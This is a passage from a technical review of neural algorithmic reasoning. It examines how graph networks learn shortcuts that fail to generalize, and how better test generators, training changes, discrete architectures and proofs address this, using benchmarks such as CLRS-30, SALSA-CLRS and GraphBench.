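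Graph-level accuracy, which requires every node to be correct, becomes very strict as graphs grow. A network with independent errors on one node in a thousand would solve 45% of 800-node graphs and 20% of 1,600-node graphs, so a falling score is not by itself evidence of a shortcut. A perfect score doesn't rule out a shortcut either, because a network using the wrong rule scores 100% if the generator never draws an input on which that rule fails.

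### Other families of graphs

The networks in *SALSA-CLRS* train on Erdős–Rényi graphs of up to 16 nodes. The 15 test sets combine five sizes with three families. One is again Erdős–Rényi, with edge probabilities just high enough to keep the graph connected. Watts–Strogatz graphs start as a ring in which each node has 4, 6 or 8 nearby neighbors, and the generator then redirects 5% to 20% of the edges at random. The third family consists of the Delaunay graphs described earlier. These are the pointer graph network's scores on breadth-first search without hints, again for nodes and then for whole graphs:

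| Family | 16 nodes | 80 nodes | 160 nodes | 800 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős–Rényi | 100% / 100% | 99.8% / 88.7% | 99.5% / 54.9% | 99.0% / 0.2% |
| Watts–Strogatz | 100% / 100% | 95.5% / 13.1% | 88.7% / 0.1% | 75.9% / 0% |
| Delaunay | 100% / 100% | 98.2% / 35.1% | 90.4% / 0.3% | 53.6% / 0% |

The graph families make no difference at 16 nodes, where all the graphs are shallow. Large Delaunay graphs are much deeper than large Erdős–Rényi graphs, so the losses there could come from errors that build up over many steps and don't establish that the network learned a wrong rule. The 16-node results for Dijkstra's algorithm are more suggestive of a wrong rule, because the same type of network solved 94.6% of the Erdős–Rényi graphs but only 76.4% of the Watts–Strogatz graphs of the same size.

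A new graph family can also change the range of the answers. One task asks for the distance from a given node to the node farthest from it. On graphs of 800 nodes, fifty times the training size, the pointer graph network solved every Erdős–Rényi graph and no Delaunay graph. The Erdős–Rényi answers are around 4, well within the training range, so the larger size required no new values. The Delaunay answers are around 17, about twice the largest distance in a comparable training sample.

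These scores date from 2023. In the October 2026 study, all 23 networks solved breadth-first search on every 800-node Delaunay graph. The comparison is not exact, because a fixed rule turns the newer networks' output into pointers, whereas the earlier networks had to learn to choose the pointers.

A newer collection changes the family and the size together. Stoll, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *GraphBench*, train on a million graphs of 16 nodes for each task and test on 10,000 graphs of 128 nodes. At the easy level, the training graphs come from three families and the test graphs from six. At the medium level, all training graphs are Erdős–Rényi, and at the hard level the test set also leaves that family out. The table shows the best average F1 score among five models:

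| Task | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridges | 98.3% | 96.2% | 96.8% |
| Minimum spanning tree | 85.7% | 85.0% | 85.5% |
| Bipartite matching | 79.9% | 72.1% | 73.1% |
| Steiner tree | 70.7% | 64.6% | 69.3% |
| Maximum clique | 54.1% | 51.9% | 53.9% |

The best score rises slightly from medium to hard on all five tasks, so a graph family absent from training is not necessarily harder. Erdős–Rényi graphs with a fixed edge probability also change greatly between 16 and 128 nodes. Stoll and colleagues had expected larger differences between the levels. They also tested trained models on graphs of up to 512 nodes and found that spanning-tree and Steiner-tree scores improved with size, but they caution that average degree and connectivity change too.

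Their validation graphs come from the same families as the test graphs and are the same size. This helps with a problem that Mahdavi and colleagues had found on CLRS-30, which is that small validation graphs cannot be used to distinguish good networks from bad ones. However, it also means that the model is selected using the same kinds of graphs it is tested on.

If the target is one known graph family, training on every family may be unnecessary. Georgiev and colleagues found that it helps to choose the training family by its Tree Mover's Distance to the target, which compares the tree-shaped neighborhoods around the nodes of two graphs. This makes the network more useful on the target, but the improvement is little evidence that it has learned the algorithm.

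### Pairs that differ in one respect

Nearly identical inputs with different correct answers leave few cues for a wrong rule to depend on. The twin graphs for bridge finding are one example, and Mahdavi and colleagues describe a case that would work the same way for depth-first search. In a ring of nodes numbered in order, a search from node 1 moves to node 2 and continues around, so every node except node 1 points to the one before it. Removing the edge 1–2 sends the search around the other way and reverses all those pointers. Only two nodes have lost a neighbor, so a rule based on nearby structure would keep most of its old answers.

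Pairs can also use a change that should not affect the answer. *Lost in Serialization* (2025) studies this kind of invariance in language models that reason about graphs. Test designers have to check that the algorithm's answer really should stay the same. If nodes 2 and 3 swap numbers in the five-node graph from the opening section, breadth-first search breaks the tie at node 4 differently, and node 4's pointer leads to a different place in the graph. Distances and bridges don't depend on the numbering, so they are safer to compare.

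Besides the share of pairs with two right answers, it is worth reporting the share that get the same answer twice, which measures how often the network ignores the change. For the bridge network, this was inferred, and the second number would have measured it directly. The main limitation is that a pair tests only the one distinction its designer thought of.

### Timing, and inputs outside the training range

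A final answer can be right even when the steps came at the wrong time. In the breadth-first search networks of Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi, a node marked too early may still point to the correct neighbor by luck. They therefore measure how far from the source the search keeps correct time. Let $q(d)$ be the share of nodes at distance $d$ that the network first marks as reached at exactly step $d$. The exact-timing radius is

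$$r = \max\{\,d : q(d') \ge 0.95 \text{ for every } d' \le d\,\}.$$

A search that stops after two steps has a radius of 2 on any deeper graph, however many pointers it gets right. One of the flooding networks had correct timing for only 11 steps on clique chains about 77 edges deep. The radius also shows where the failure occurs, which a single percentage cannot do.

However, the radius requires a network that outputs its intermediate states, and it counts a correct procedure with different timing as wrong. It also pools the nodes of all graphs in a test set, so up to 5% of the nodes at each distance can be mistimed without lowering the radius. Those nodes could all be in a few graphs that fail completely, so it is useful to report graph-level accuracy as well.

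They also recommend checking whether every input and every aggregate, such as a sum over neighbors, stays within its training range on large test graphs. This can be done before training any model. For their degree input, 71% of the nodes in the 800-node random graphs had a value of at least 1.5, compared with 0.4% of the training nodes.

An unusual value is grounds for suspicion but doesn't prove failure, since most of these networks were still exact on the clique chains. The audit would also have missed the benchmark models that flood after a fixed number of steps, unless it had covered the number of steps.

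### What a rule scores without a network

A network's score means little without a trivial rule's score for comparison. Before looking at any network's results, Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi scored two such rules on breadth-first search. The first always points to the lowest-numbered neighbor. The second marks every node as reached at step 1 and then chooses pointers the way their networks do.

| Test graphs | Lowest-numbered neighbor | All reached at step 1 |
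|---|---|---|
| Erdős–Rényi, 16 nodes | 32.7% | 61.3% |
| Erdős–Rényi, 800 nodes | 24.0% | 25.7% |
| Delaunay, 800 nodes | 26.4% | 27.0% |
| Chains of 64 cliques | 18.5% | 19.9% |
| Mazes, 1,024 nodes | 53.7% | 53.8% |

A node-level score of 54% on the mazes would not be impressive, because most nodes there have so few neighbors that a fixed choice is often right. Neither rule solved any whole graph in the sets where graphs have more than 16 nodes.

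Trivial rules set a minimum score, but comparing a model with the suspected shortcut reveals more. If the shortcut scores well, the test cannot distinguish it from the algorithm. The bridge test in *GraphBench* appears to have this weakness, despite its variety of graph families. With the published settings, two of the families attach each new node by a single edge. This produces trees, in which every edge is a bridge, so a rule that repeatedly deletes single-edge nodes finds them all. Erdős–Rényi graphs with 128 nodes and $p = 0.11$ almost never contain a bridge, and when they contain none, the rule correctly finds none.

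Another family consists of two communities, with each possible edge between them present with probability 0.01. Two groups of 64 have about 41 connecting edges, so unlike the twin graphs, they have no bridge between them. With groups of 8, the same setting would produce exactly one connecting edge in about a third of graphs. Only the remaining family, in which 7% of new nodes attach by three edges and the rest by one, might contain some bridges with a cycle on both sides. The deletion rule should therefore score close to 100%. The best model's 96% to 98% doesn't show that it checks for cycles, and the similar scores at the three levels are less surprising.

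### Every test set has a generator too

The new inputs for any of these tests have to be generated, so the next network can train on them. A high score is then no better evidence that the network executes the algorithm than the old score was. For example, BERT trained on both SimpleLogic samplers scored high on both but failed on a third, slightly altered one.

A network trained on the twin graphs could also learn a shortcut. It might count the edges between two dense communities and report a bridge when there is exactly one. This rule would fail on three communities arranged in a ring, with one edge between each pair. Each connecting edge is the only one between its two communities, but none is a bridge, because removing it leaves the two connected through the third. Once the training set includes these graphs too, the designer needs a new test.

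The objection is right that no finite set of examples can single out an algorithm that works on inputs of any size. But training on a new generator doesn't always produce a new shortcut. For example, the 200 clique chains that removed the floods also fixed failures on graphs with much higher degrees. A test can give better evidence than a fitted score in several ways, though each has its own drawback.

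One way to separate execution from shortcuts is to design the test after training has ended, because a network cannot have adapted to a graph generator that did not exist yet. If the network then makes no mistakes on $m$ random graphs from that generator, its error rate on such graphs is below about $3/m$ with 95% confidence. That is 0.3% for 1,000 graphs, but about 9% for the 32 graphs of a CLRS-30 test set. The guarantee covers only that generator, and it weakens as soon as researchers use the results to choose their next network. Mahdavi and colleagues accordingly call for refining test sets as models improve.

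Designing tests late also gives researchers more freedom to pick the result they like. Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi limited this freedom by writing down many of their criteria and predictions in advance, and they report the ones that failed. For example, they expected that adding deep, dense training graphs would leave the rate of floods unchanged, but it fell to zero.

Searching for the worst case avoids sampling, and it is unusually practical here because the reference algorithm can label any input. There are $2^{15} = 32{,}768$ graphs on six numbered nodes, so a computer can test a network on all of them. Of these, 90 consist of two triangles joined by an edge, the smallest case in which the deletion rule fails. A uniform sample of 32 graphs would include one of these only about 8% of the time. The number of graphs grows quickly, to about 2 million at seven nodes and 268 million at eight.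 Graphs this small cannot contain a node with 15 neighbors, so testing all of them would not have caught the flood. For larger graphs, one can only search for failures without checking every graph, and the search may miss some.

Checking internal steps can expose a wrong rule that no test input has triggered, as the circuit analysis of the reachability network did. But this check takes much more work per network and may reject a correct procedure that differs from the reference. It also provides evidence only for the inputs on which someone checks the steps. The flooding networks, for example, had matched every step in training.

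Only a proof can establish how a network behaves on every input. Nerem, Chen and colleagues (2026) take this approach for the shortest-path problem in *Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths*, but a proof applies only to networks that meet its assumptions.

### What to state about the generator

Published descriptions of the CLRS-30 generator differ on the edge probability. Veličković and colleagues mention only "a certain edge probability". Mahdavi and colleagues give 0.5 for most tasks, while *SALSA-CLRS* gives the squares of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9, a range from 0.01 to 0.81. These descriptions may refer to different versions of the software.

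The difference matters for the two-step search from the opening section, which 64-node test graphs almost never expose at $p = 0.5$. At $p = 0.09$, one of the squared values, about 35 of the 64 nodes lie more than two edges from the source, so a single test graph would expose the search. Whether the benchmark can detect this shortcut therefore depends on $p$, which its paper does not report.

*SALSA-CLRS* has a smaller discrepancy of the same kind. The paper describes multiplying the minimum edge probability for a connected graph by a random factor between 1 and 2, but Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi found that the factor goes up to 3 in the released code.

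A report of a score should give the generator's exact settings at every size, preferably with the code, and describe the resulting inputs, including their depth, node degrees, range of answers, and how often ties and unreachable nodes occur. Readers also need to know whether the training or validation data came from the same generator, whether the researchers chose the test before or after seeing results, and how many steps the network received. The report should give node-level and graph-level accuracy for each training run, along with the score of the best simple rule the researchers could think of.

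## Training changes that make shortcuts less useful

Better tests can expose shortcuts, but preventing them requires changing the training or the network. The methods in this section change training so that the regularity behind a shortcut no longer predicts the answer. A network that relies on that regularity then makes mistakes, and training to reduce the loss moves it toward another rule.

Let $B$ again be the set of inputs on which a shortcut and the algorithm disagree, and let $Q$ be the distribution of training inputs. Compared with exact execution, the shortcut adds roughly

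$$Q(B)\cdot\bar\ell_B$$

to the average training loss, where $\bar\ell_B$ is its average loss on inputs in $B$. If only one training graph in a million falls in $B$, this penalty is negligible. Taking a share $\varepsilon$ of the training set from another generator $R$ raises $Q(B)$ to at least $\varepsilon R(B)$. Drawing more graphs from the old generator leaves it unchanged.

### More graphs, and more varied graphs

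Mahdavi and colleagues increased the training set for each task from 1,000 to 100,000 inputs without changing the generator. Across the 24 tasks that remain distinct without hints, the mean test score rose from 60.93% to 69.23%. They describe this as a remedy for scarce data rather than a solution.

Extra data helps with cases that a small sample misses by chance. For example, the original 1,000 graphs may include none that has a node without edges, while a set of 100,000 includes about 49. But extra data doesn't raise the expected share of these graphs in the training set, and 100,000 graphs still include no trees.

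Ibarz and colleagues changed the training distribution. Their software generates new examples throughout training, with sizes that cycle through 4, 7, 11, 13 and 16 nodes. It picks a new edge probability for each graph, up to 0.9 for most tasks and up to 0.45 for three tasks whose runs would otherwise get too long. In string matching, the text and pattern have 20 letters in total, 1 to 8 of them in the pattern.

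The two-step search from the opening section rarely goes wrong on 16-node graphs with $p = 0.5$, but with $p = 0.2$ an average of 6.8 nodes lie more than two edges from the source, including a few that the source cannot reach at all. Training on these sparser graphs therefore penalizes stopping after two steps. However, they are still Erdős–Rényi graphs, which at any density rarely consist of two communities joined by one edge.

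The best average on the benchmark rose from 52.31% to 75.98%, but Ibarz and colleagues had changed the hints, the decoders and the processor as well as the generator. They then removed the improvements one after another from a model trained on all thirty tasks. The largest drop came when they went back to feeding the network true hints during training, a change unrelated to the generator.

### Positions with random gaps

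Both groups also replaced the evenly spaced position features with random numbers between 0 and 1, sorted so that the order of the nodes stays the same. A network can then no longer rely on a gap of 1/16 between consecutive nodes. It also gets practice with narrower gaps. Among 16 random positions, the chance that two neighboring ones are closer than 1/64, the spacing in the test graphs, is

$$1-\left(1-\tfrac{1}{64}\right)^{16}\approx 22\%.$$

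Mahdavi and colleagues found that random positions slow down training, so they used them for only about half of the graphs and kept even spacing for the rest. The mean over 24 tasks rose from 69.23% to 71.11%. The gain was larger on tasks where the order of the nodes matters:

| Task | Evenly spaced | Random |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix-chain order | 80.69% | 92.07% |
| Maximum subarray | 26.60% | 47.85% |
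| Depth-first search | 25.36% | 31.71% |
| Topological sort | 82.62% | 84.17% |
| String matching | 8.24% | 7.67% |

Spacing was evidently a large part of the problem in matrix-chain order, but only a small part in depth-first search.

Another variant replaces the position numbers with a feature for each pair of nodes that equals 1 if the first node comes before the second. This feature has the same form in a graph of any size. With a processor that connects all nodes, this variant averaged 61.23% on the same seven order-dependent tasks, compared with 63.24% for random positions and 54.85% for even spacing. Without explicit positions, a network has to work out the full order from pairwise comparisons, which is itself hard.

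### Why ordinary augmentation fails

Augmentation, which alters a training input and keeps its label, is a common way to remove misleading cues in image recognition, but it rarely suits algorithmic tasks because altering the input usually changes the correct output. A slightly cropped photograph of a cat can keep its label. DropEdge, a standard method for graph networks, deletes random edges and keeps the labels, which can make them wrong. On the numbered ring described earlier, deleting the edge 1–2 changes every depth-first pointer except node 1's, so in a ring of six nodes, five of the six old labels are wrong.

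Mixup, another standard method, averages two inputs and their labels, which can produce a wrong label. Suppose the inputs are the lists (1, 2, 9) and (8, 3, 1), whose average is (4.5, 2.5, 5). In the sorting task, each element points to its predecessor in sorted order, and the smallest points to itself. The second element of the averaged list is the smallest, so it should point to itself. But the second element points to the first in one original list and to the third in the other, so the averaged label gives the correct answer no weight.

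Researchers can always alter a training input and run the algorithm on it to get a correct label, but this only produces another training example. An alteration adds something new if they know in advance that it leaves part of the computation unchanged, because the network can then learn to treat the original and altered inputs alike.

### Inputs that share the algorithm's next step

Bevilacqua, Nikiforou and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning with Causal Regularisation*, built different inputs on which an algorithm performs the same step. For example, bubble sort starting from the left first compares 2 with 1 and swaps them on both 2, 1, 3 and 2, 1, 5, 3. The position of the extra number matters, because on 2, 5, 1, 3 the algorithm first compares 2 with 5 and swaps nothing.

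Their method, Hint-ReLIC, gives the network an input and an extended version of it. Let $z_i$ be the network's vector for one possible hint value, such as "node 2 is the parent of node 4", and let $z_i'$ be the vector for the same value on the extended input. With a learned measure of similarity $\phi$, the main part of the loss is

$$-\log\frac{\exp\phi(z_i,z_i')}{\sum_{j\ne i}\exp\phi(z_i,z_j')}.$$

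This term is small when $z_i$ resembles $z_i'$ more than it resembles the vectors for the alternatives, such as node 3 being the parent. Another term penalizes differences between the probabilities the network computes on different versions.

The extension depends on the algorithm. For shortest paths and spanning trees, it is a subgraph with no edge to the original. For algorithms based on depth-first search, it is a group of higher-numbered nodes attached to the node the search is just entering, and the loss ignores all later steps. For sorting, it is extra elements at the end of the list. Adding these elements leaves the steps unchanged only for insertion sort, and Bevilacqua and colleagues accept this extension as an approximation for the other three sorting algorithms. They prove that a representation with the required invariance also gives the same prediction for the next step, but not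 that training produces such a representation.

They also added a second change, which gives the network every hint pointer in reverse as well. The table separates its effect:

| Task | Ordinary hints | With reversed pointers | Hint-ReLIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly connected components | 38.53% | 31.40% | 76.79% |
| All-pairs shortest paths | 46.51% | 46.28% | 72.23% |
| Quicksort | 70.53% | 85.69% | 93.30% |
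| Insertion sort | 75.28% | 87.21% | 92.70% |
| Bridges | 93.75% | 97.70% | 99.32% |
| Breadth-first search | 99.64% | 99.93% | 99.00% |

The new loss accounts for all of the gain on the first two tasks, but the reversed pointers account for most of it on insertion sort. The extended inputs have at most one more node than the largest training input, so training on larger graphs cannot explain the improvement.

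Its bridge score is the highest among these methods, but that score comes from the benchmark's usual test graphs. The method never computes the correct output for an extended graph, so a network doesn't learn from these graphs which of the new edges are bridges. Nobody has reported how such a network does on the twin graphs.

### Inputs that share the whole run

Rodionov and Prokhorenkova wanted the same benefit without hints, so they looked for different inputs on which an algorithm takes the same steps. A sorting algorithm that only compares elements takes the same steps on 0.2, 0.1, 0.3 as on 0.6, 0.5, 0.9, because the relative order is the same. The standard algorithms for minimum spanning trees also depend only on which edges are lighter than which. For each training input, the researchers drew new values, arranged them in the same relative order, and trained the network to give each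 node a similar vector on both inputs at every step.

The sorting score rose from 90.67% to 98.74%. The standard error over five training runs fell from 8.22 to 1.12 points, so the method may mainly have prevented occasional bad runs. The binary search score rose from 85.29% to 87.12%. Spanning tree scores hardly changed, going from 92.89% to 93.15% for Kruskal's algorithm and from 85.70% to 85.20% for Prim's. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova suggest that algorithms with long sequences of steps need stronger guidance.

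The method does not extend to shortest paths, which depend on the sums of lengths as well as their order. If a direct road has length 5 and a detour has parts of length 2 and 4, the direct road is shorter. Changing the parts to 1 and 3 keeps the order of the three lengths but makes the detour shorter.

The new values also come from the same uniform distribution as the old ones, and Rodionov and Prokhorenkova expect other distributions to teach the network more. The smallest gap among 16 uniform values averages 1/255, so training seldom includes lists with nearly equal values. Such lists would be a good test of whether the network had learned to use only the order of the values.

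### A new shortcut from invariance training

The alterations themselves follow a pattern that a network can exploit. Dong and Qin (2026), in *Evaluating invariance training with certified answer-changing controls in neural graph algorithms*, tested for this with minimum spanning trees. For example, if a triangle's edges 1–2, 2–3 and 1–3 have weights 1, 2 and 5, the tree consists of the first two edges. Attaching two new nodes, 4 and 5, through an edge 2–4 of weight 0.5 and an edge 4–5 of weight 0.6 doesn't change the old edges' labels, because no cycle passes through both old and new nodes. But adding an edge 3–5 of weight 0.7 creates a route from 2 to 3 through 4 and 5 whose edges are all lighter than 2–3, so 2–3 drops out of the tree.

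They trained graph transformers to give the same answers when a subgraph was attached through one edge. They then measured how often the predictions wrongly changed after such an attachment, and how often the networks responded when an attachment through two edges did change the answer. As a further check, they lowered the weight of one edge inside the original graph so that it entered the tree. The results are for 16-node graphs with 16-node attachments:

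| Training | Wrongly changed | Responded to two-edge attachment | Responded to new weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.91% | 97.6% | 99.5% |
| Attached graphs with correct labels | 0.94% | 76.9% | 99.6% |
| The same, with a strong penalty for changed predictions | 0.56% | 68.9% | 99.5% |
| Strong penalty, without labels for attached graphs | 0.52% | 66.0% | 99.5% |
| Loss similar to Hint-ReLIC's, strongly weighted | 0.91% | 69.4% | 99.5% |

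The networks became much less responsive to attachments that change the answer, although their accuracy on unaltered 16-node graphs and their response to a changed weight stayed almost the same. An evaluation with only those two measures would have missed the problem. Every attachment in training had left the answer unchanged, so training did not penalize a rule that gives attached material too little influence. In the notation above, $Q(B)$ was zero for that rule. On 64-node graphs, the problem was visible without a special test, since F1 scores fell from about 0.96 to between 0.76 and 0.94.

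This trade-off isn't inherent to the task. Dong and Qin ran the ordinarily trained network separately on each block of the graph (a part that stays connected when any one node is removed). This eliminated the wrong changes and kept the response to two-edge attachments at 98.1%. They suggest that the training data include attachments that change the answer, but they have not tried this.

Their experiment does not directly test Hint-ReLIC, which uses separate subgraphs for this task and applies its loss to intermediate steps. The two-edge attachments also had lighter connecting edges than the training attachments, which could explain part of the lost response.

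### Results under a changed generator

Most of the gains above were measured on test graphs from the benchmark's usual generator. When researchers have changed the generator, broad randomization has done less well than the benchmark scores suggest. Mahdavi and colleagues trained their bridge network on 100,000 graphs, but it still failed on 993 of 1,000 twin pairs. They leave training on more diverse kinds of graphs to future work.

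Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi trained breadth-first search networks on the same five graph sizes that Ibarz and colleagues used, with varying edge probabilities. Six of the 23 networks still flooded on deep, dense graphs. Varying the size and density of small random graphs could not have prevented this, because graphs of 16 nodes are too small to contain the missing cases.

The clearest successes came from small, specific additions. The 200 clique chains that removed every flood made up about 3% of the enlarged training set, and adding a tiny share of mazes with loops greatly improved the maze solvers. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* got a similar improvement by removing graphs that were too deep for the network. In all three cases the researchers knew, or had a theory of, what was wrong with the training data. Randomizing positions likewise required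 somebody to notice that they were evenly spaced. None of these methods can be expected to remove a regularity that nobody has identified, unless the new data happens to break it.

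## Architectures and proofs that tie a model to the algorithm

Changing the training data works best when researchers already know which regularity a network exploits. Another approach is to limit shortcuts of any kind through the network's design. Some designs restrict the information a network can carry from one step to the next. Theorems also show that networks of certain designs must compute the algorithm's answers if their training loss is low enough.

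### Dropping the hidden state

Standard networks can bypass their hints because they also carry full hidden vectors from step to step. *On the Markov Property of Neural Algorithmic Reasoning* (Bohde, Liu and colleagues, 2024) points out that the algorithm does not need those vectors, because the hints in CLRS-30 contain its entire state, which determines the next state. In insertion sort, for example, the next state depends only on the current order, the element inserted last and the current position.

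Their ForgetNet therefore drops the hidden vectors. If $x^{(t)}$ stands for the encoded inputs and predicted hints at step $t$, and $P$ for the processor, the change is from

$$h^{(t)} = P\big(x^{(t)},\, h^{(t-1)}\big) \quad\text{to}\quad h^{(t)} = P\big(x^{(t)}\big).$$

Anything the network needs to remember must now pass through the hints. The table gives test scores on 64-node inputs, averaged over ten runs:

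| Task | With hidden state | ForgetNet | G-ForgetNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth-first search | 30.33% | 97.12% | 74.31% |
| Insertion sort | 70.62% | 95.19% | 98.40% |
| Bridges | 89.58% | 94.74% | 99.43% |
| Simple string matching | 80.32% | 62.22% | 97.02% |
| All-pairs shortest paths | 53.00% | 38.14% | 56.32% |
| Average of all 30 tasks | 73.20% | 78.64% | 82.89% |

ForgetNet beat the baseline on 23 of the 30 tasks, although depth-first search accounts for about two fifths of the gain in the average. Bohde and colleagues attribute the worse results on other tasks to training. Early on, the network predicts the first hint badly and then has to produce the correct second hint from a wrong state. Hidden vectors can help the network work around such errors. Their second model, G-ForgetNet, passes the vectors through a learned gate, and a penalty encourages the gate to close. It beat the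 baseline on all 30 tasks but lost much of ForgetNet's gain on depth-first search.

A network without hidden vectors can still learn a wrong rule for a single step. For example, the breadth-first networks without a carried state never flooded on the deep clique chains but made many mistakes on dense random graphs. ForgetNet also builds on the training method of Ibarz and colleagues, which passes soft predictions rather than firm choices from one step to the next, so small errors can grow.

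### A finite set of states

*Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning* (Rodionov and Prokhorenkova, ICML 2025) removes the soft predictions as well, by requiring every node and edge to be in one of a fixed, finite set of states. For breadth-first search, a node is either reached or not, and an edge is either a pointer or not. After each step, the network picks the highest-scoring state for every node and edge and discards everything else.

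The discrete network also uses hard attention, in which each attention head takes only the message of the highest-scoring neighbor. With one head, a node receives exactly one message, however many neighbors it has. Ordinary attention takes a weighted average over all neighbors, so the top neighbor's share can shrink as their number grows. If one neighbor has 100 times the weight of each of the others, it supplies 88% of the average among 15 neighbors but only 9% among 1,000.

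Edge weights and node positions don't fit into a finite set of states, so the network keeps them in a separate channel. Attention compares states first and uses the numbers only to break ties, for example to find the lowest-numbered neighbor already reached. For tasks such as shortest paths, a fixed module can keep a number, increase it by one, or pass it along an edge and add it to others, so the network has to learn when to use each operation but not how to add.

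This makes it possible to check a trained network completely. In breadth-first search, a node's next state depends only on its own state and the state of the node whose message it receives, which leaves four cases:

| Node | Sender of the message | Correct next state |
|---|---|---|
| Not reached | Not reached | Not reached |
| Not reached | Reached | Reached |
| Reached | Not reached | Reached |
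| Reached | Reached | Reached |

One must also confirm that an unreached node always selects a reached neighbor over an unreached one, and that attention breaks ties and edge states update correctly. These checks are also finite. If they all pass, each step of the network matches the algorithm on every graph, so a run of any length does too. Such a network cannot flood, however deep or dense the graph is. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova checked their trained models this way by hand and guarantee that the models follow the algorithm on graphs of any size.

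After training on graphs of at most 16 nodes, the networks got every node right on all six *SALSA-CLRS* tasks when tested on graphs of up to 1,600 nodes. The pointer graph network had found only 23.1% of the depth-first pointers on the largest graphs. A single discrete network trained on all six tasks also got every node right. Without the rounding to states, the network did no better than the older models.

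With so few states, a validation score is much more informative than usual. Two node states and two edge states give four cases with two possible outcomes each, so there are only $2^4 = 16$ rules for updating a node, and a validation set that covers every case can distinguish them. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova note that in this setting, a perfect score on sufficiently diverse validation data implies a correct rule for graphs of every size. But their networks never reached a perfect validation score on breadth-first search without hints. Even with hints, training is not guaranteed to succeed, although validation would reveal a wrong rule.

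The design also limits what a network can compute. A node with one attention head receives a message from only one neighbor at a time, so it cannot average over all its neighbors in a single step. The model therefore cannot follow the hints of some CLRS-30 algorithms. The reference algorithm still determines how many steps the network runs.

### Sorting 2, 4, 6, 3, 7 with six states

Mylonas and Spyropoulos, who had found that the standard insertion-sort network prepares its answer too early, built a discrete network for the same algorithm. Its graph is a chain, so each list position exchanges messages only with its neighbors. Each node holds a number and one of six states describing its role in the algorithm.

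The algorithm inserts one element at a time into the sorted part of the list on its left. The role $k$ follows the element on its way left, $i$ marks the position just before it, and $j$ marks where the insertion began. One node can be $j$ and $k$ at once, another waits to become the next $j$, and the remaining nodes have no role. In the list 2, 4, 6, 3, 7, the first three numbers are already in order, so the first element that has to move is the 3. The table gives the position of each role before every step:

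| Step | List | $i$ | $k$ | $j$ | Comparison | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 4 6 3 7 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 6 > 3 | Swap |
| 2 | 2 4 3 6 7 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 > 3 | Swap |
| 3 | 2 3 4 6 7 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 < 3 | End this insertion |
| 4 | 2 3 4 6 7 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 6 < 7 | End, list sorted |

The network doesn't learn to compare numbers. For each direction of each link in the chain, it receives a comparison bit that equals 1 if the sender's number is larger than the receiver's. A small trained network combines this bit with the roles of the two nodes and sets a gate $g_{uv}$ to 0 or 1. The number $s_v$ at node $v$ then becomes

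$$s_v' = \sum_{u} g_{uv}\, s_u + \Big(1 - \sum_{u} g_{uv}\Big)\, s_v,$$

where the sums run over the neighbors of $v$. In step 1, the gates between positions 3 and 4 open in both directions and all others stay closed. Position 3 gets $1 \cdot 3 + (1-1) \cdot 6 = 3$, and position 4 gets 6 in the same way, so the two numbers swap.

Step 3 needs information from farther away. Comparing 2 and 3 at the left end finishes the insertion, and position 5 must take over the roles $j$ and $k$ at once. But position 5 receives information only from position 4, which isn't involved in the comparison. Mylonas and Spyropoulos therefore add a global node that collects information from every link and sends the result to every position. This node has to focus on the link between $i$ and $k$ and determine whether the insertion continues.

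In training, the network receives the correct state at every step and learns to predict the next roles and numbers. An additional loss trains the global node to predict whether the insertion continues or ends. After training only on lists of 16 numbers, the network sorted every test list of 16, 64 and 128 numbers and predicted every role correctly. Without the additional loss, it sorted none of the test lists, even those of 16 numbers, although the global node still received all the information it needed.

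The perfect score at length 128 comes from very long runs. Insertion sort by neighbor swaps takes about 73 steps on a random list of 16 numbers and about 4,200 on one of 128. A network with independent errors would have to make fewer than three per million steps to finish 99% of the longer runs without a mistake. Rounding to fixed states after each step makes this possible because it removes any error too small to change a state.

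This is still a test result, not a proof. One could check the swap gate on every possible input, since there are at most $6 \cdot 6 \cdot 2 = 72$. But the global node uses ordinary soft attention over all the links, and its focus on the relevant link may weaken on longer lists. Suppose the two directions of the link between $i$ and $k$ receive 99% of its attention at length 16, and all the other links have equal scores. If the scores stay the same, that share falls to about 92% at length 128 and about 1% at length 100,000.

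Lists with repeated values would also be a useful test. The training lists have almost no ties, so exactly one of the comparison bits between $i$ and $k$ is 1. For two equal numbers, both bits are 0, a combination the global node was never trained to handle.

### How much of the algorithm comes from the designer

In the discrete insertion sort, the designer supplies the chain, the comparisons, the list of roles, the form of a swap and the signal that ends an insertion. The network learns when to open the gates, how the roles move and which link the global node reads. Mylonas and Spyropoulos acknowledge that another algorithm would need its own graph, states and global information. The six *SALSA-CLRS* tasks required less tailoring because they share one architecture, but their states still come from the reference algorithm's hints.

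The discrete networks work with single numbers and exact comparisons, which is a large part of why they can be checked. This restriction weakens one of the original reasons for training a neural network to execute an algorithm, which was to apply the algorithm's steps to richer data. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova leave noisy real-world data to future work.

A network may be able to learn more of the control flow. *Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026) describes a trained interpreter, a program that runs other programs, with proofs of correctness for inputs and runs of unlimited length. The interpreter learns without seeing the expert control states. The paper also notes that an older design, the recursive Neural Programmer-Interpreter, provably recovers decimal addition and several sorting algorithms, so learned programs with guarantees are not limited to graphs.

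### What low loss can prove about shortest paths

A discrete network must pass its check after training. Nerem and colleagues instead prove that a low enough loss on a few small graphs guarantees good answers on all graphs, even for a network with continuous vectors. Their theorem covers $K$ steps of Bellman–Ford, which find the shortest distances over paths of at most $K$ edges. The theorem assumes that edge lengths are not negative and that the network, like the algorithm, takes a minimum over neighbors at each step.

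A version with five parameters shows why a few graphs can be enough. If $x_u$ is the current distance of node $u$ and $w_{uv}$ the length of the edge to $v$, the network computes

$$h_v = \sigma\Big(c \cdot \min_{u}\, \sigma\big(a_1 x_u + a_2 w_{uv} + b_1\big) + b_2\Big),$$

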